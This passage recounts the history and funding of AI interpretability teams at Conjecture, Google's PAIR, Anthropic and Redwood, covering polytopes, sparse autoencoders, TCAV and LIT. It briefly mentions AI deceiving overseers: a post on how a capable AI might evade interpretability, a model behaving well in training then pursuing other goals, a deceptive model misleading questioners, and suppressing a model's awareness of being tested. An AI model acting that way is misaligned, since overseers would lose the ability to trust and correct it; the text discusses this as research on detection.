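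This also suggested an explanation for polysemantic neurons. Suppose one neuron responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both are active, a later neuron for cars can pass its threshold while the later neurons for cats, clocks and dogs stay below theirs. The pattern of neurons above and below threshold resolves the ambiguity that each neuron has by itself. Someone who looks only at directions misses the role of these thresholds.

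### What the measurements showed

Black and colleagues tested three predictions on InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small.

Conjecture's researchers expected a polysemantic direction to pass through several regions that each had a single meaning. When they clustered the networks' activations, most of the groups were about one thing, such as a type of animal in InceptionV1 or strings of DNA in GPT-2. Clustering the codes instead also worked, which is a little surprising because a code records only whether each neuron is on, not how strongly it fires. One group contained "http" and "https", another decimal points, and another words for the patients in medical trials.

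The result is weaker evidence for polytopes than it seems. As the team notes in the paper, any method that groups very similar activations should find inputs with similar meanings. The team also ran a standard method for finding directions on one layer of GPT-2, and the directions it found largely had one meaning each. As Olah's team had claimed, well-chosen directions often had a single meaning even though single neurons had several.

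The second prediction was that a network would place more boundaries between pictures of different things than between pictures of the same thing. The team measured the density of boundaries between two activations as

density = number of neurons whose digit differs ÷ distance between the activations

In the two-neuron example, the codes for (2, 1) and (4, 2) differ by one digit and the points are about 2.24 apart, so the density is about 0.45. Dividing by distance matters because pictures of different things also tend to produce activations that are further apart. In the trained InceptionV1, the density was higher between categories than within them. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew in later layers, and was absent from an untrained network. This is the most convincing of the three results because the team had a control and didn't have to judge by eye what a group of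 inputs had in common.

Finally, the team expected the network's answer to change where scaling an activation up or down made it cross many boundaries. This was only partly right. Scaling down crossed a dense shell of boundaries about halfway between the original activation and zero. Scaling up crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the answer often changed anyway. The boundaries therefore indicated how far researchers could shrink an activation before its meaning changed, but not how far they could enlarge it.

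Polytopes describe a ReLU network exactly, whereas directions are an approximation, but the exactness makes polytopes harder to use. A researcher can list the directions active in a picture and think about each separately. Black and colleagues had no similar way to break a polytope into parts, and they were not sure the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. GPT-2 posed a further problem because its neurons switch on gradually instead of at a sharp threshold, which blurs the boundaries between its polytopes. The team had also not worked out how to include attention.

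### The November 2022 retrospective

Conjecture (2022) reviewed its own work in *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work*, published on 23 November, and concluded that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. The company judged interpretability research by whether people could now do something they couldn't do before, and by that standard it called the practical use of polytopes "negligible". It made a similar criticism of a post by the team on how a capable AI might evade interpretability methods, which discussed a neglected problem but offered no technical solution.

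Conjecture blamed both its ideas and its way of working. It thought its interpretability team had spent too long polishing the polytope paper and responding to feedback, partly because it feared embarrassment. Money was also a reason, because Conjecture had approached charitable funders of alignment research after all and spent a few months making its work easier for them to assess. It now thought it should have built products sooner and concentrated on venture capital. It was setting up a separately branded product arm called Lemma Labs.

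The team had already replaced long projects with much shorter cycles of experiment and review. Conjecture said it had learned more about interpretability in the previous two months than in the first six. It also promised to publish faster, even if some results were wrong or silly. The engineers had built software for running large models and looking inside them. The company considered this software as good as that of many big industrial labs.

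By the end of 2022, Conjecture had a dedicated interpretability team with its own staff, research questions and tools. The founders meant it to last, since they sought investors partly to give researchers security for years.

### An early sparse autoencoder

The team's most influential work was the post *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which followed the new approach to publishing. In it, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge described their results as preliminary and incomplete, and said they were sharing them early so that others could build on them.

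The post took up a problem left over from the polytope study. Sorting activations into clusters puts each one in a single group, as if only one feature could be present at a time. A sparse autoencoder allows several. It turns a list of activations, x, into a longer list of feature strengths, c, and then tries to rebuild x from c:

c = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Dc

Each column of the table D is the direction of one learned feature. Training adjusts W, b and D to make this quantity small:

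|x − x̂|² + α · (sum of the strengths in c)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features, so the autoencoder should find the few that best account for each input.

An autoencoder might reconstruct activations well from features the network doesn't actually use, so the researchers tested the method on artificial data made from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions. For each true feature, they found the learned feature with the most similar direction, then averaged the similarities. They had not been confident that the method would recover the features, but with a suitable value of α it did so almost completely, even when D had room for up to eight times as many features as the data contained.

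The Conjecture researchers also tried the method on a small language model they had trained. The results differed enough from those on artificial data that the researchers could not tell whether the method had worked. They had no list of true features to compare with, so they proposed indirect checks. For example, if two autoencoders of different sizes learn the same features, those features are more likely to be real.

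Other researchers took up the method quickly. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeated the experiment on artificial data and released the code, since Conjecture's code was proprietary. It also mentions a replication by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. In 2023, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to separate the features of a one-layer transformer. Sharkey co-authored *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), which found that such features were on average easier to interpret than neurons, as measured by OpenAI's automated scores.

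The post therefore probably did more for the field than the much longer polytope paper. Conjecture can't take sole credit for the idea, which Anthropic was also pursuing, and DeepMind's later disappointment with sparse autoencoders also applies to the post.

### Cognitive emulation and the departures

On 25 February 2023, less than 11 months after its launch, Conjecture announced a new primary research direction in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). It would try to build AI systems out of simpler parts that people understood from the start, so that developers could predict the limits of what a system could do. It would no longer concentrate on explaining ordinary networks after training.

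Conjecture used the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing how. Most AI developers make their systems more capable by adding more of it. Conjecture wanted to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was. It planned to copy the steps of human reasoning, not the brain's neurons, and wanted systems that were good at chess "for the same reasons humans are good at chess". AlphaZero, by contrast, was stronger than earlier chess programs that contained much more human knowledge. Conjecture accepted that its approach would take longer to produce advanced AI.

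The proposal kept the aim of understanding what a system does but made much of the team's existing research less central, because parts designed to be understandable need less analysis afterwards. The company withheld the technical details, saying that other developers were racing to build systems as powerful as possible, so it is hard to judge how realistic the proposal was. The company also argued that people have long experience of keeping human-level abilities safe. One reader replied that companies run by humans often behave dangerously, including those that say they care about AI safety.

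Another reader argued in a comment on *Cognitive Emulation* that a small organisation is most useful when it produces things others can adopt, such as Conjecture's interpretability research, whereas the new plan would matter only if the company was extraordinarily successful. A third replied that nobody knew how to solve alignment, so an approach unlike all the others was welcome. The later use of sparse autoencoders supports the argument for producing work others can adopt, since other labs could use the method without taking up anything else from Conjecture.

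Conjecture lost most of its interpretability work when it changed direction. Many of its interpretability researchers then left, including Sharkey, and several continued the work elsewhere. Sharkey and Braun went to Apollo Research, a London organisation founded in 2023 that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Millidge co-founded Zyphra, a company that trains its own models.

### Outside criticism and the company's reply

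In June 2023, the anonymous critics who had assessed Redwood reviewed Conjecture in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* and called most of the startup's published research low in quality. One critic was a technical safety researcher and the other a non-technical member of the effective altruism community, which supports much safety research. They wrote that the polytope work had unclear hypotheses and limited evidence that appeared to be cherry-picked, and they rated Redwood's indirect object study and causal scrubbing as more original and rigorous.

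They also thought the company had hired too fast, growing from 4 people to at least 22 before it had a promising result, under leaders with little research experience. They doubted it could satisfy investors without contributing to the race it wanted to avoid. Some of their other accusations, about how the company presented itself to funders and officials, came from confidential sources, and outsiders cannot check them.

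Conjecture's leaders called the post a hit piece that relied on private conversations and criticised strategies they had already dropped. They agreed that their research output had been weak, and pointed out that they had said so themselves. They thought the real disagreement was about strategy, because Conjecture opposed the large labs' attempts to build superintelligence, while many people in the safety community worked with those labs. The critics answered that more than 90% of their post came from public information and their own impressions, and they softened its tone but did not rewrite it.

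Conjecture thought it had polished its papers too much, while the critics found them hard to follow and wanted the company to publish less and test more. One reader defended the company, saying it was making many quick attempts in the hope of a rare success, so most of its posts were never meant to meet the standard of a conference paper. The critics asked how anyone was supposed to judge a research organisation except by its output.

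The sparse autoencoder post supports the company on this point. It was unfinished and its method did not work properly on a real model, but waiting for better results would have delayed others who could improve it. The polytope paper supports the critics, because it took months and the extra time went into presentation rather than into a sharper test of whether regions explain more than directions do.

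### The company in 2026

Conjecture now says it builds language models and controllable systems on top of them, and does not mention an interpretability team. Its page on cognitive emulation, written partly for customers, recommends training models for specific, predictable tasks, using them sparingly as components, and automating office workflows with what the company calls reliable AI macros. Leahy led the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

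## Google's interpretability groups and their different purpose

Google employed interpretability researchers for years before Anthropic or Conjecture existed. Their stated purpose was to help people build, check and use AI systems, not to prevent an AI catastrophe. The teams at Anthropic, DeepMind and Redwood were formed for quite different reasons.

### PAIR and Google Brain

In *PAIR* (2017), Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas of Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, announced People + AI Research, an initiative to study and redesign the ways people interact with AI. PAIR's three main audiences were the people who build AI, domain experts and the general public, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's new PAIR initiative focuses on the 'human side' of AI* (2017). Emily Reif, a PAIR engineer, says in *Emily Reif* that she makes tools for researchers, students, laypeople and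 other end users, and her projects include one for pathologists.

Viégas and Wattenberg still led PAIR in 2021. They had become known for data visualizations such as an animated map of winds across the United States. One meteorologist told them the map had clarified patterns he had been looking at for 25 years. They hoped to do something similar for neural networks.

Been Kim, a research scientist at Google Brain, often wrote papers with PAIR's members. On her website, Kim argues that people and machines should communicate in high-level concepts that make sense to everyone, however much they know about machine learning. She gave a keynote on this at ICLR 2022, a leading machine learning conference. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), the ultimate goal was to be able to ask an algorithm why it had made a decision and get an explanation.

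Google reorganised its responsible AI work in early 2021. *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google* (Moghadam, 2021) announced that Croak, a vice-president, would lead a new centre of expertise on responsible AI within Google Research. The centre combined five or six existing teams, and PAIR belonged to it by 2023 at the latest. By May 2021, Google had dismissed both leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, after a dispute over a paper on language models. Google disputes this account. That month, Croak promised to double the AI ethics research staff to 200. A year later, Google would not give any figures, and a former team member said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened", according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light on details* (2022). The figure of 200 covers far more than interpretability, so it gives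 little indication of how many people worked on interpretability.

PAIR had staff, leaders, its own tools and several years of support, but its agenda went beyond interpretability to include publishing design guides and methods for documenting datasets. Kim's agenda was much closer to that of a dedicated interpretability team, though she wrote her papers with changing groups of co-authors instead of a fixed staff.

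### Testing with concept activation vectors

The best-known method from these groups is testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues designed it for people with little or no machine learning expertise (*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, 2017). Feature attribution scores pixels rather than the concepts, such as stripes, that a doctor or designer thinks in. TCAV measures how much a concept the user chooses affects a network's answers, without retraining the network.

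Suppose someone wants to know whether stripes matter when an image classifier recognises zebras:

1. **Gather examples.** Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. For some concepts, 30 pictures were enough.
2. **Fit a classifier.** Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
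3. **Take its direction.** The classifier draws a flat boundary between the two sets. The direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector, v.
4. **Measure the sensitivity.** For each zebra photograph, calculate whether the network's score for "zebra" would rise or fall if the activations moved slightly in the direction v.
5. **Count.** The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which it would rise.

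The sensitivity in step 4 is

S = v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + … + vₙgₙ

where gᵢ is the rate at which the zebra score rises as neuron i becomes more active. Take an invented layer with two neurons and v = (0.6, 0.8). If g is (2, −0.5) for one zebra photograph, then S = 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so more stripiness would raise the score. If g is (−1, 0.5) for another, S is −0.2 and the score would fall. When S is positive for 90 out of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. The size of S makes no difference to the result, so a weak effect counts as much as a strong one.

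Even a random set of pictures gives some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and discarded a concept unless its scores differed consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a misleading result in which dots seemed important for zebras.

Unlike an ordinary linear probe, TCAV also tests whether a model's output is sensitive to a concept. But the direction TCAV learns from examples of a concept may capture other things the examples have in common. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first, probably because of the suits and ties in the photographs of CEOs.

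Google's researchers tried TCAV on GoogLeNet, the network that OpenAI's Clarity team later studied neuron by neuron. As expected, stripes mattered when the network classified zebras, and red mattered for fire engines. The concept "female" was highly relevant to aprons, although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender. That finding is useful to a developer worried about bias, even without an explanation of the circuit behind it.

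The researchers also tested the method in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions and measured accuracy to estimate whether each network relied on the picture or the words. The TCAV scores closely matched these estimates.

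Fifty people then looked at saliency maps, which highlight important pixels, and rated how much the picture and the caption mattered to the network. The maps conveyed the right answer only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and people were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is good evidence against those maps, but the comparison with TCAV was uneven because the researchers checked TCAV's scores directly and did not test whether people could use them.

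In a medical example of how TCAV might help domain experts, the team applied it to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For the mildest grade of disease, the model gave too much weight to a type of aneurysm more typical of the next grade, which was consistent with its tendency to rate mild cases as moderate. The doctor who advised the team said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight, but TCAV could only identify the likely source of the error, not correct it.

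Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promoted TCAV beyond the research community by presenting it in his keynote at the company's 2019 developer conference. By October 2021 the method was popular enough that *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) studied how an attacker might manipulate its results.

### The Language Interpretability Tool

PAIR's Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) brings many existing methods together in a web browser. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (*The Language Interpretability Tool*, 2020) built it to help users explore why a model made a prediction, when it performs poorly, and what happens if they change the input in a controlled way.

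In their first example, the researchers tested how well a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative handles negation. They searched the test data for "not" and found 56 sentences, all of which the model had classified correctly. One was "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." A saliency map suggested that "not" and "ultimate" mattered most to the prediction. To check, they deleted "not", and the prediction became strongly positive. When they kept "not" but replaced "ultimate" with "worst", the prediction became mildly positive.

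In another example, the researchers used LIT to examine a model that works out which person a pronoun refers to, such as a technician or a customer. For occupations in which fewer than a quarter of workers are women, the model was right 83% of the time when a male pronoun referred to the worker, but only 37.5% of the time when a female pronoun did. LIT made this failure easy to find, but the researchers needed only the model's answers and a table of results, not the model's internal activity.

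The third example was a news summary that wrongly said a cricket captain had been replaced "by former captain". LIT retrieved 25 similar examples from the training data, in which "captain" appeared 34 times and "former" 16 times. That made the training data a plausible cause, though the researchers did not confirm it by removing the examples and retraining the model.

LIT can also display every attention head and map a layer's activations, so it overlaps with the mechanistic teams' tools. But it is designed to work with almost any language model that a developer can run from Python, and it gives less control over the model's internals than Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool for very large models. PAIR also released LIT's code, which Anthropic did not do for Garcon.

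A small team maintained LIT. The first version could handle about 10,000 examples at once, and a later version, renamed the Learning Interpretability Tool, could handle 100,000 and also accepted images and tables. Croak (2023), in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*, reported that people across Google used LIT widely to debug models, review releases, find fairness problems and clean up datasets. This is Google's own account and gives no user numbers, but it describes a tool that had become part of ordinary product work. In 2022, interpretability had no comparable role at Anthropic, which had not yet released a product.

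### Testing explanations on 200 people

Researchers can test whether explanations help people. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), Kim and researchers at MIT and Stanford tested TCAV and several other methods on models with known faults. They created these faults by planting a misleading clue in the training data, such as a hospital's tag on every X-ray of children in one age group. A model trained on these images learns to identify that age group by the tag instead of the bones.

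The researchers confirmed each fault before testing any explanations. They added the clue to images that the model had put in other categories and counted how many it then moved to the category associated with the clue. They called a model faulty if it moved more than 85% of the images, and normal if it moved fewer than 10% for every clue they tested.

They then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned half the groups about possible misleading clues and told the others nothing. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

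| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, a saliency method | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, which suggests some doubt but not rejection. The training examples did not help people tell the models apart, since the rating was 3 in every case.

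Measurements of the explanations help explain this. Saliency methods often highlighted the hospital tag even in models that did not use it, so they could raise false alarms. TCAV was less prone to false alarms, but it could detect the tag only if someone thought to test for tags. It also failed to detect a blurred background, even when the researchers tested for blur.

In the husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, the snow was visible and the explanations highlighted it. Adebayo and colleagues studied the harder case, in which people do not know what to look for and may never see a picture containing the clue. Only about half of their participants had ever trained a model, and 52 of the 200 had no familiarity with machine learning, so specialists might have done better.

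In November 2022, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* argued that some explanations may reveal unknown clues after all, and proposed a measure for comparing different kinds of explanation. But measuring how much information an explanation contains cannot show whether people will notice it, so the result for users still stands.

### Differences from the safety teams

| | Google's user-centred groups | Safety-motivated teams |
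|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Which concepts, words or training examples affect this prediction? | What algorithm does the network carry out, and could it produce dangerous behaviour? |
| Audience | Developers, domain experts and the public | Other interpretability and alignment researchers |
| Measure of success | People understand or debug a model better | An explanation survives experiments on the network |
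| Publication | Conference papers, open-source tools and interactive essays | Company websites and online forums, as well as conference papers |

The difference in purpose affects which failures matter. A developer who suspects gender bias can gather examples, run TCAV and act on the result. DeepMind's alignment team worried about a model that hides its aims, and in that case nobody may know which concept to test for. The 2022 user study was about harmless clues in pictures of dogs, but it showed the same weakness, since explanations that can confirm a suspected problem are much less useful to people who don't already suspect it.

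Google's groups were also good at studying users. Clarity and Anthropic produced more detailed explanations, but in 2021 and 2022 they rarely measured whether anyone else could use them to catch a fault. Clarity's auditing game and Anthropic's later tests with AI agents came closer to measuring this, as Adebayo and colleagues did with people.

The two groups also shared ideas and people. The TCAV paper thanks Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert, both later members of Clarity, for the use of their code. TCAV represents a concept as a direction in a layer's activations, much as "Zoom In" later described features. Kim co-wrote DeepMind's study of chess concepts in AlphaZero and, with Paul Christiano and others, a 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks. Julius Adebayo had a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder.

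Kim was also interested in basic science. In her keynote she argued for studying AI systems as scientific objects, according to TWIML's *Studying Machine Intelligence with Been Kim* (2022). She describes one of her 2022 papers as treating neural networks like a new species in the wild, similar to Olah's comparison with biology. Conjecture had hoped to find where a language model stores a fact and edit it there, but Kim and three co-authors later found that knowing where a fact is stored did not predict which edits would succeed.

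Simple methods like those used in TCAV have since become useful for safety. Anthropic's researchers found a direction by comparing contrasting examples, as TCAV does, and used it to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. This worked because they already had a specific suspicion, which is also when TCAV did best in the user study.

### Moves to Harvard and Google DeepMind

Wattenberg joined Harvard in autumn 2021, and Viégas was due to follow in spring 2022. They planned to stop managing PAIR day to day but continue to provide strategic direction, according to Harvard SEAS's *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty*. They now run a laboratory together at Harvard. Its researchers have built a dashboard that shows people what a chatbot assumes about them, such as their age, gender and class. The dashboard uses the model's internal activity to help ordinary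 users, which was PAIR's original purpose.

PAIR continued after its founders' day-to-day involvement ended, but interpretability became a smaller part of its work. In *Responsible AI at Google Research*, Dixon and Terry (2023), the group's new co-leads, describe tools for writing prompts, classifiers for abusive comments, and studies of artists who use image generators. They also report an update to LIT and new methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. This programme is reasonable for a group concerned with how people use AI, but it also shows that a group with such a broad remit may last for years and not keep interpretability as its priority.

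Google merged Brain with DeepMind in April 2023, but Responsible AI stayed in Google Research, as Pichai and Hassabis explained in *Google DeepMind*, so PAIR was still in Google Research a month later. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind to be closer to where the company builds its models. Wattenberg's profile, *Martin Wattenberg*, now describes him as a part-time member of "Google DeepMind's PAIR".

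Kim also works at Google DeepMind, which has a separate language model interpretability team under Neel Nanda. Kim and Nanda co-wrote *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that a language model should help people understand it through conversation, tracking what they know and where they are confused. For example, a model that had learned new chess ideas could give a grandmaster puzzles just beyond their current ability.

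The paper separates this goal from safety more clearly than Google's earlier work did. A conversation may miss important behaviour, and a deceptive model may mislead the person it is talking to, so the researchers think that inspecting a model's internals may be better suited to high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two methods by questioning a model while changing its activations, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery, and looking for contradictions between its answers and its internal activity. The paper reports no experiment testing this idea.

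## Who paid for the teams

Investors paid for the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Conjecture, and donors paid for Redwood Research's. DeepMind and OpenAI paid for theirs from company budgets and published no figures for them. Because of these differences in funding, some teams had more time and freedom than others, and some were at greater financial risk when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

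### Anthropic's two rounds

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. In April 2022 the company raised another $580 million. FTX chief executive Sam Bankman-Fried led that round, and his associates Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh joined it. Tallinn, McClave and the Center invested again.

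Anthropic didn't state in either funding announcement how much of the money would go to interpretability. It said in the first that the money would pay for computationally intensive research on large systems that are "steerable, interpretable, and robust", and in the second that it would help build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying the safety of such systems. Headcounts don't help much in estimating interpretability's share, because a lot of the money must have gone on computing that several teams used.

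Equity suited this kind of work because the sums were so large. Anthropic's computing cluster cost tens of millions of dollars a year in 2021, and Redwood's largest single grant in this period would not have covered one year of it. The investors also seem to have been patient. When Anthropic raised its first round, Dario Amodei said the company expected to focus on research in the immediate term, and it had no product when it raised its second.

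### Redwood's grants

Open Philanthropy, funded mostly by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was Redwood's main funder. In 2021 it recommended four grants to Redwood totalling $9.42 million, followed by $10.7 million over 18 months and later another $5.3 million. Longterm Wiki, which collects grant records, dates the 2021 grants to November and the later two awards to August 2022 and June 2023.

All of this was general support, which Redwood could spend as it chose, so it could take up interpretability in late 2021 and drop it in 2023 without applying for a new grant each time. Redwood's outside critics estimated that about a third of the money went on Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley that Redwood ran for people from several organisations. They also estimated that Redwood paid a fairly junior research engineer $150,000 to $250,000 a year, compared with $40,000 to $50,000 for an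 academic researcher in the same area, so the grants paid for fewer people than they would have at a university.

The critics also thought that Redwood and its funder were too close. Open Philanthropy had one of its chief executives on Redwood's board and many of its staff in the Constellation office. The critics thought this made it harder to assess Redwood without bias and gave Redwood less reason to publish, since its main funder could ask what it was doing. Open Philanthropy's staff still told Redwood that it was growing too fast, though they kept funding the growth.

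### Conjecture's investors

Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from venture investors. The investors it named were Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe; the investor Daniel Gross; Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of the Tezos cryptocurrency; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried. It did not say how much each invested. The founders expected that appealing to many investors would let them choose those who supported the company's mission, and that researchers would then have years of security.

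Conjecture's ten million dollars was about what Redwood received in its first year and less than 2% of what Anthropic had raised by then. It was enough to hire more than 20 people, but not to employ them for long without further investment or income. Of the three new organisations, Conjecture had the most to gain from a quick commercial success.

### The call for interpretability proposals

Open Philanthropy also offered money for interpretability to people outside the new teams. On 28 October 2021, its staff member Asya Bergal published a call for proposals with Nick Beckstead, who had investigated the first grants to Redwood (abergal 2021, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*). Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* covered interpretability, measuring risks, improving human feedback, and making AI systems truthful.

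Anyone, including people who worked in industry, could apply to Open Philanthropy for up to $1 million over two years. Applicants had to explain how their project would reduce the chance that power-seeking AI systems take control of the future away from people, and Open Philanthropy said it would examine these explanations critically. The grants covered single projects and were not renewable, although Open Philanthropy might invite successful applicants to ask for more. These grants could pay for good research but could hardly have sustained a dedicated team.

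Chris Olah wrote the interpretability part of the call while he was building Anthropic's team. In *Interpretability*, he distinguished safety problems that developers know about from those they don't. Developers can test for a known problem and use human feedback to train it away, but nobody tests for an unknown one. In the worst case, a model might behave well during training because it understands that it is being trained, then pursue other goals. Programmers find unexpected faults in ordinary software partly by reading the code, so Olah wanted researchers to turn a network's weights into something people could read in the same way.

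He cited a finding from CLIP as a sign that this could work. The model had a neuron for Asian culture that raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured". Research on bias mostly looked at a few categories such as race and gender, but inspecting CLIP's neurons also turned up pregnancy, mental health and parental status.

Olah set several conditions for proposals:

- The research should explain a network's parameters as algorithms that people can understand.
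- A rigorous account of a small part was better than a loose account of the whole.
- The method should be able to find algorithms that nobody expected, without assuming in advance what the network computes.
- It should work on standard, widely used networks.
- With enough human effort, it should plausibly be able to explain a network completely. This ruled out methods whose cost grows exponentially with the size of the model.

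The call was open to other approaches, but its conditions closely matched the Circuits programme. Google's TCAV would not have met the third condition, because a user has to name a concept before testing for it. Conjecture's original plan to accept rougher answers about bigger models would have fit the second poorly.

Nobody fully understood any nontrivial neural network. The aspirational goal was to fully understand a modern one, and Olah suggested three ways to demonstrate this. A researcher could explain each neuron in terms of the neurons in the previous layer, explain every parameter, or write the weights by hand without consulting the original. Researchers had roughly managed all three for the curve circuits in InceptionV1, and they understood about 30% of that network's neurons.

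Olah gave an example of how polysemantic neurons would obstruct an audit. If a neuron for "female" excites one for "nurse" and inhibits one for "doctor", an auditor will probably conclude that the model is biased. But if a neuron for wheels, women and trees excites one for cars, nurses and waterfalls, and several other neurons overlap with both, the auditor can't tell what the connection means. Olah asked whether researchers could measure polysemanticity automatically, and whether they could "unfold" a network into a larger one without it. The sparse autoencoders that Conjecture and Anthropic later worked on were an attempt at this unfolding.

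Awards followed in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* first listed a total of $14.5 million for all subjects, and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, now lists $16.6 million after an update in 2025. Neither page shows how much went to interpretability. Good Ventures names 24 recipients, and the six under interpretability all worked at universities. The call therefore did not directly fund the new teams, but it let a researcher at one of them define what a major funder would count as good interpretability research elsewhere.

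### A small circle of backers

Three people, either personally or through organisations they financed, had connections with most of the new teams:

| Backer | Anthropic | Redwood | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Led the first round and joined the second | About $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he helps to finance | None known |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Invested in the first round | Main funder, through Open Philanthropy | About $457,000 from Open Philanthropy for a training programme in London |
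| Sam Bankman-Fried | Led the second round | $6.6 million promised by the FTX Future Fund | Investor |

Longterm Wiki lists Tallinn as the source of grants the Survival and Flourishing Fund made in 2022. The Future Fund was Bankman-Fried's charity for projects meant to benefit the long-term future.

Redwood depended most on a single funder, Open Philanthropy, which provided nearly all its known income. Anthropic had more investors, but Sam Bankman-Fried was by far the largest. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, he bought an 8% stake for $500 million through an FTX subsidiary. The site dates the purchase to 2021, though Anthropic did not announce the round he led until April 2022. If all $500 million went into that round, it made up 86% of the total. Conjecture had the broadest set of backers for its size, most of them technology investors with no obvious connection to the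 other two organisations.

These three people were all concerned about AI catastrophe, and two of them were leading donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good. DeepMind and OpenAI did not need their money for interpretability work, but researchers at each lab depended on the priorities of one employer. OpenAI admitted in August 2022 that it was spending too little on interpretability, and no outside donor could easily have made up the difference.

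### What FTX's collapse changed

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Within days, Fortune (2022) reported that organisations funded by Bankman-Fried's charities were trying to cover budget shortfalls. According to an anonymous source in Financial Advisor, a trade magazine, about $90 million in promised Future Fund grants would never arrive. Some grantees feared that the bankruptcy court would take back money they had already received.

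Anthropic was in the best position because it had sold shares for cash, which it kept when FTX failed, although the shares changed owners. FTX's estate later agreed to sell two-thirds of the stake for $884 million, which valued the whole stake at about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid. The buyers included the trading firm Jane Street and funds managed by Fidelity. Anthropic had lost an investor who might have put in more, but the rise in the price suggests that it had little trouble attracting others.

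Redwood never received its $6.6 million from the Future Fund. The loss was more than half the size of its latest grant from Open Philanthropy, but that grant still had over a year to run and, as general support, could have funded more interpretability work. Redwood's leaders lost confidence in interpretability in the same weeks that the Future Fund collapsed, and they attribute this to disappointing research results. The collapse may have made them less willing to keep paying for work they doubted, though they have not said so in anything they have published.

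Open Philanthropy became even more important once the Future Fund, its largest rival, had gone. In November it paused most new commitments aimed at the long-term future, but it kept its existing promises and said it would provide money where needed to avoid costly disruption to its core grantees. It also invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund money, but warned that it expected to raise its standards. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* quotes Holden Karnofsky, then one of its chief executives, as saying that its available capital had fallen over the previous year. This was partly because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen. The two biggest sources of charitable money for AI safety thus weakened in the same year, for unrelated reasons. Redwood's next grant, in June 2023, was half the size of the one before, although it also had fewer researchers by then.

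Conjecture had already received its investment and lost, at most, the chance of more from Bankman-Fried. Its *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), published 12 days after the bankruptcy, said that alignment funding was heavily constrained "even before factoring in recent events". The company thanked its backers but did not believe that existing funders could support ambitious plans to expand alignment research. It still thought that many different bets would give the best chance of success, but had decided to concentrate on one unifying agenda because its funds were limited. This was a retreat from the plan Connor Leahy had described in April, for many small teams with separate ideas. Three months after the retrospective, the agenda turned out to be cognitive emulation, and many of the interpretability researchers left. Shortage of money was probably one cause, but the company's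 low opinion of its own results was another.

The collapse had no visible effect on interpretability at DeepMind and OpenAI. DeepMind's wider safety team kept growing in 2023, and OpenAI's Alignment team published its work on explaining neurons that May.

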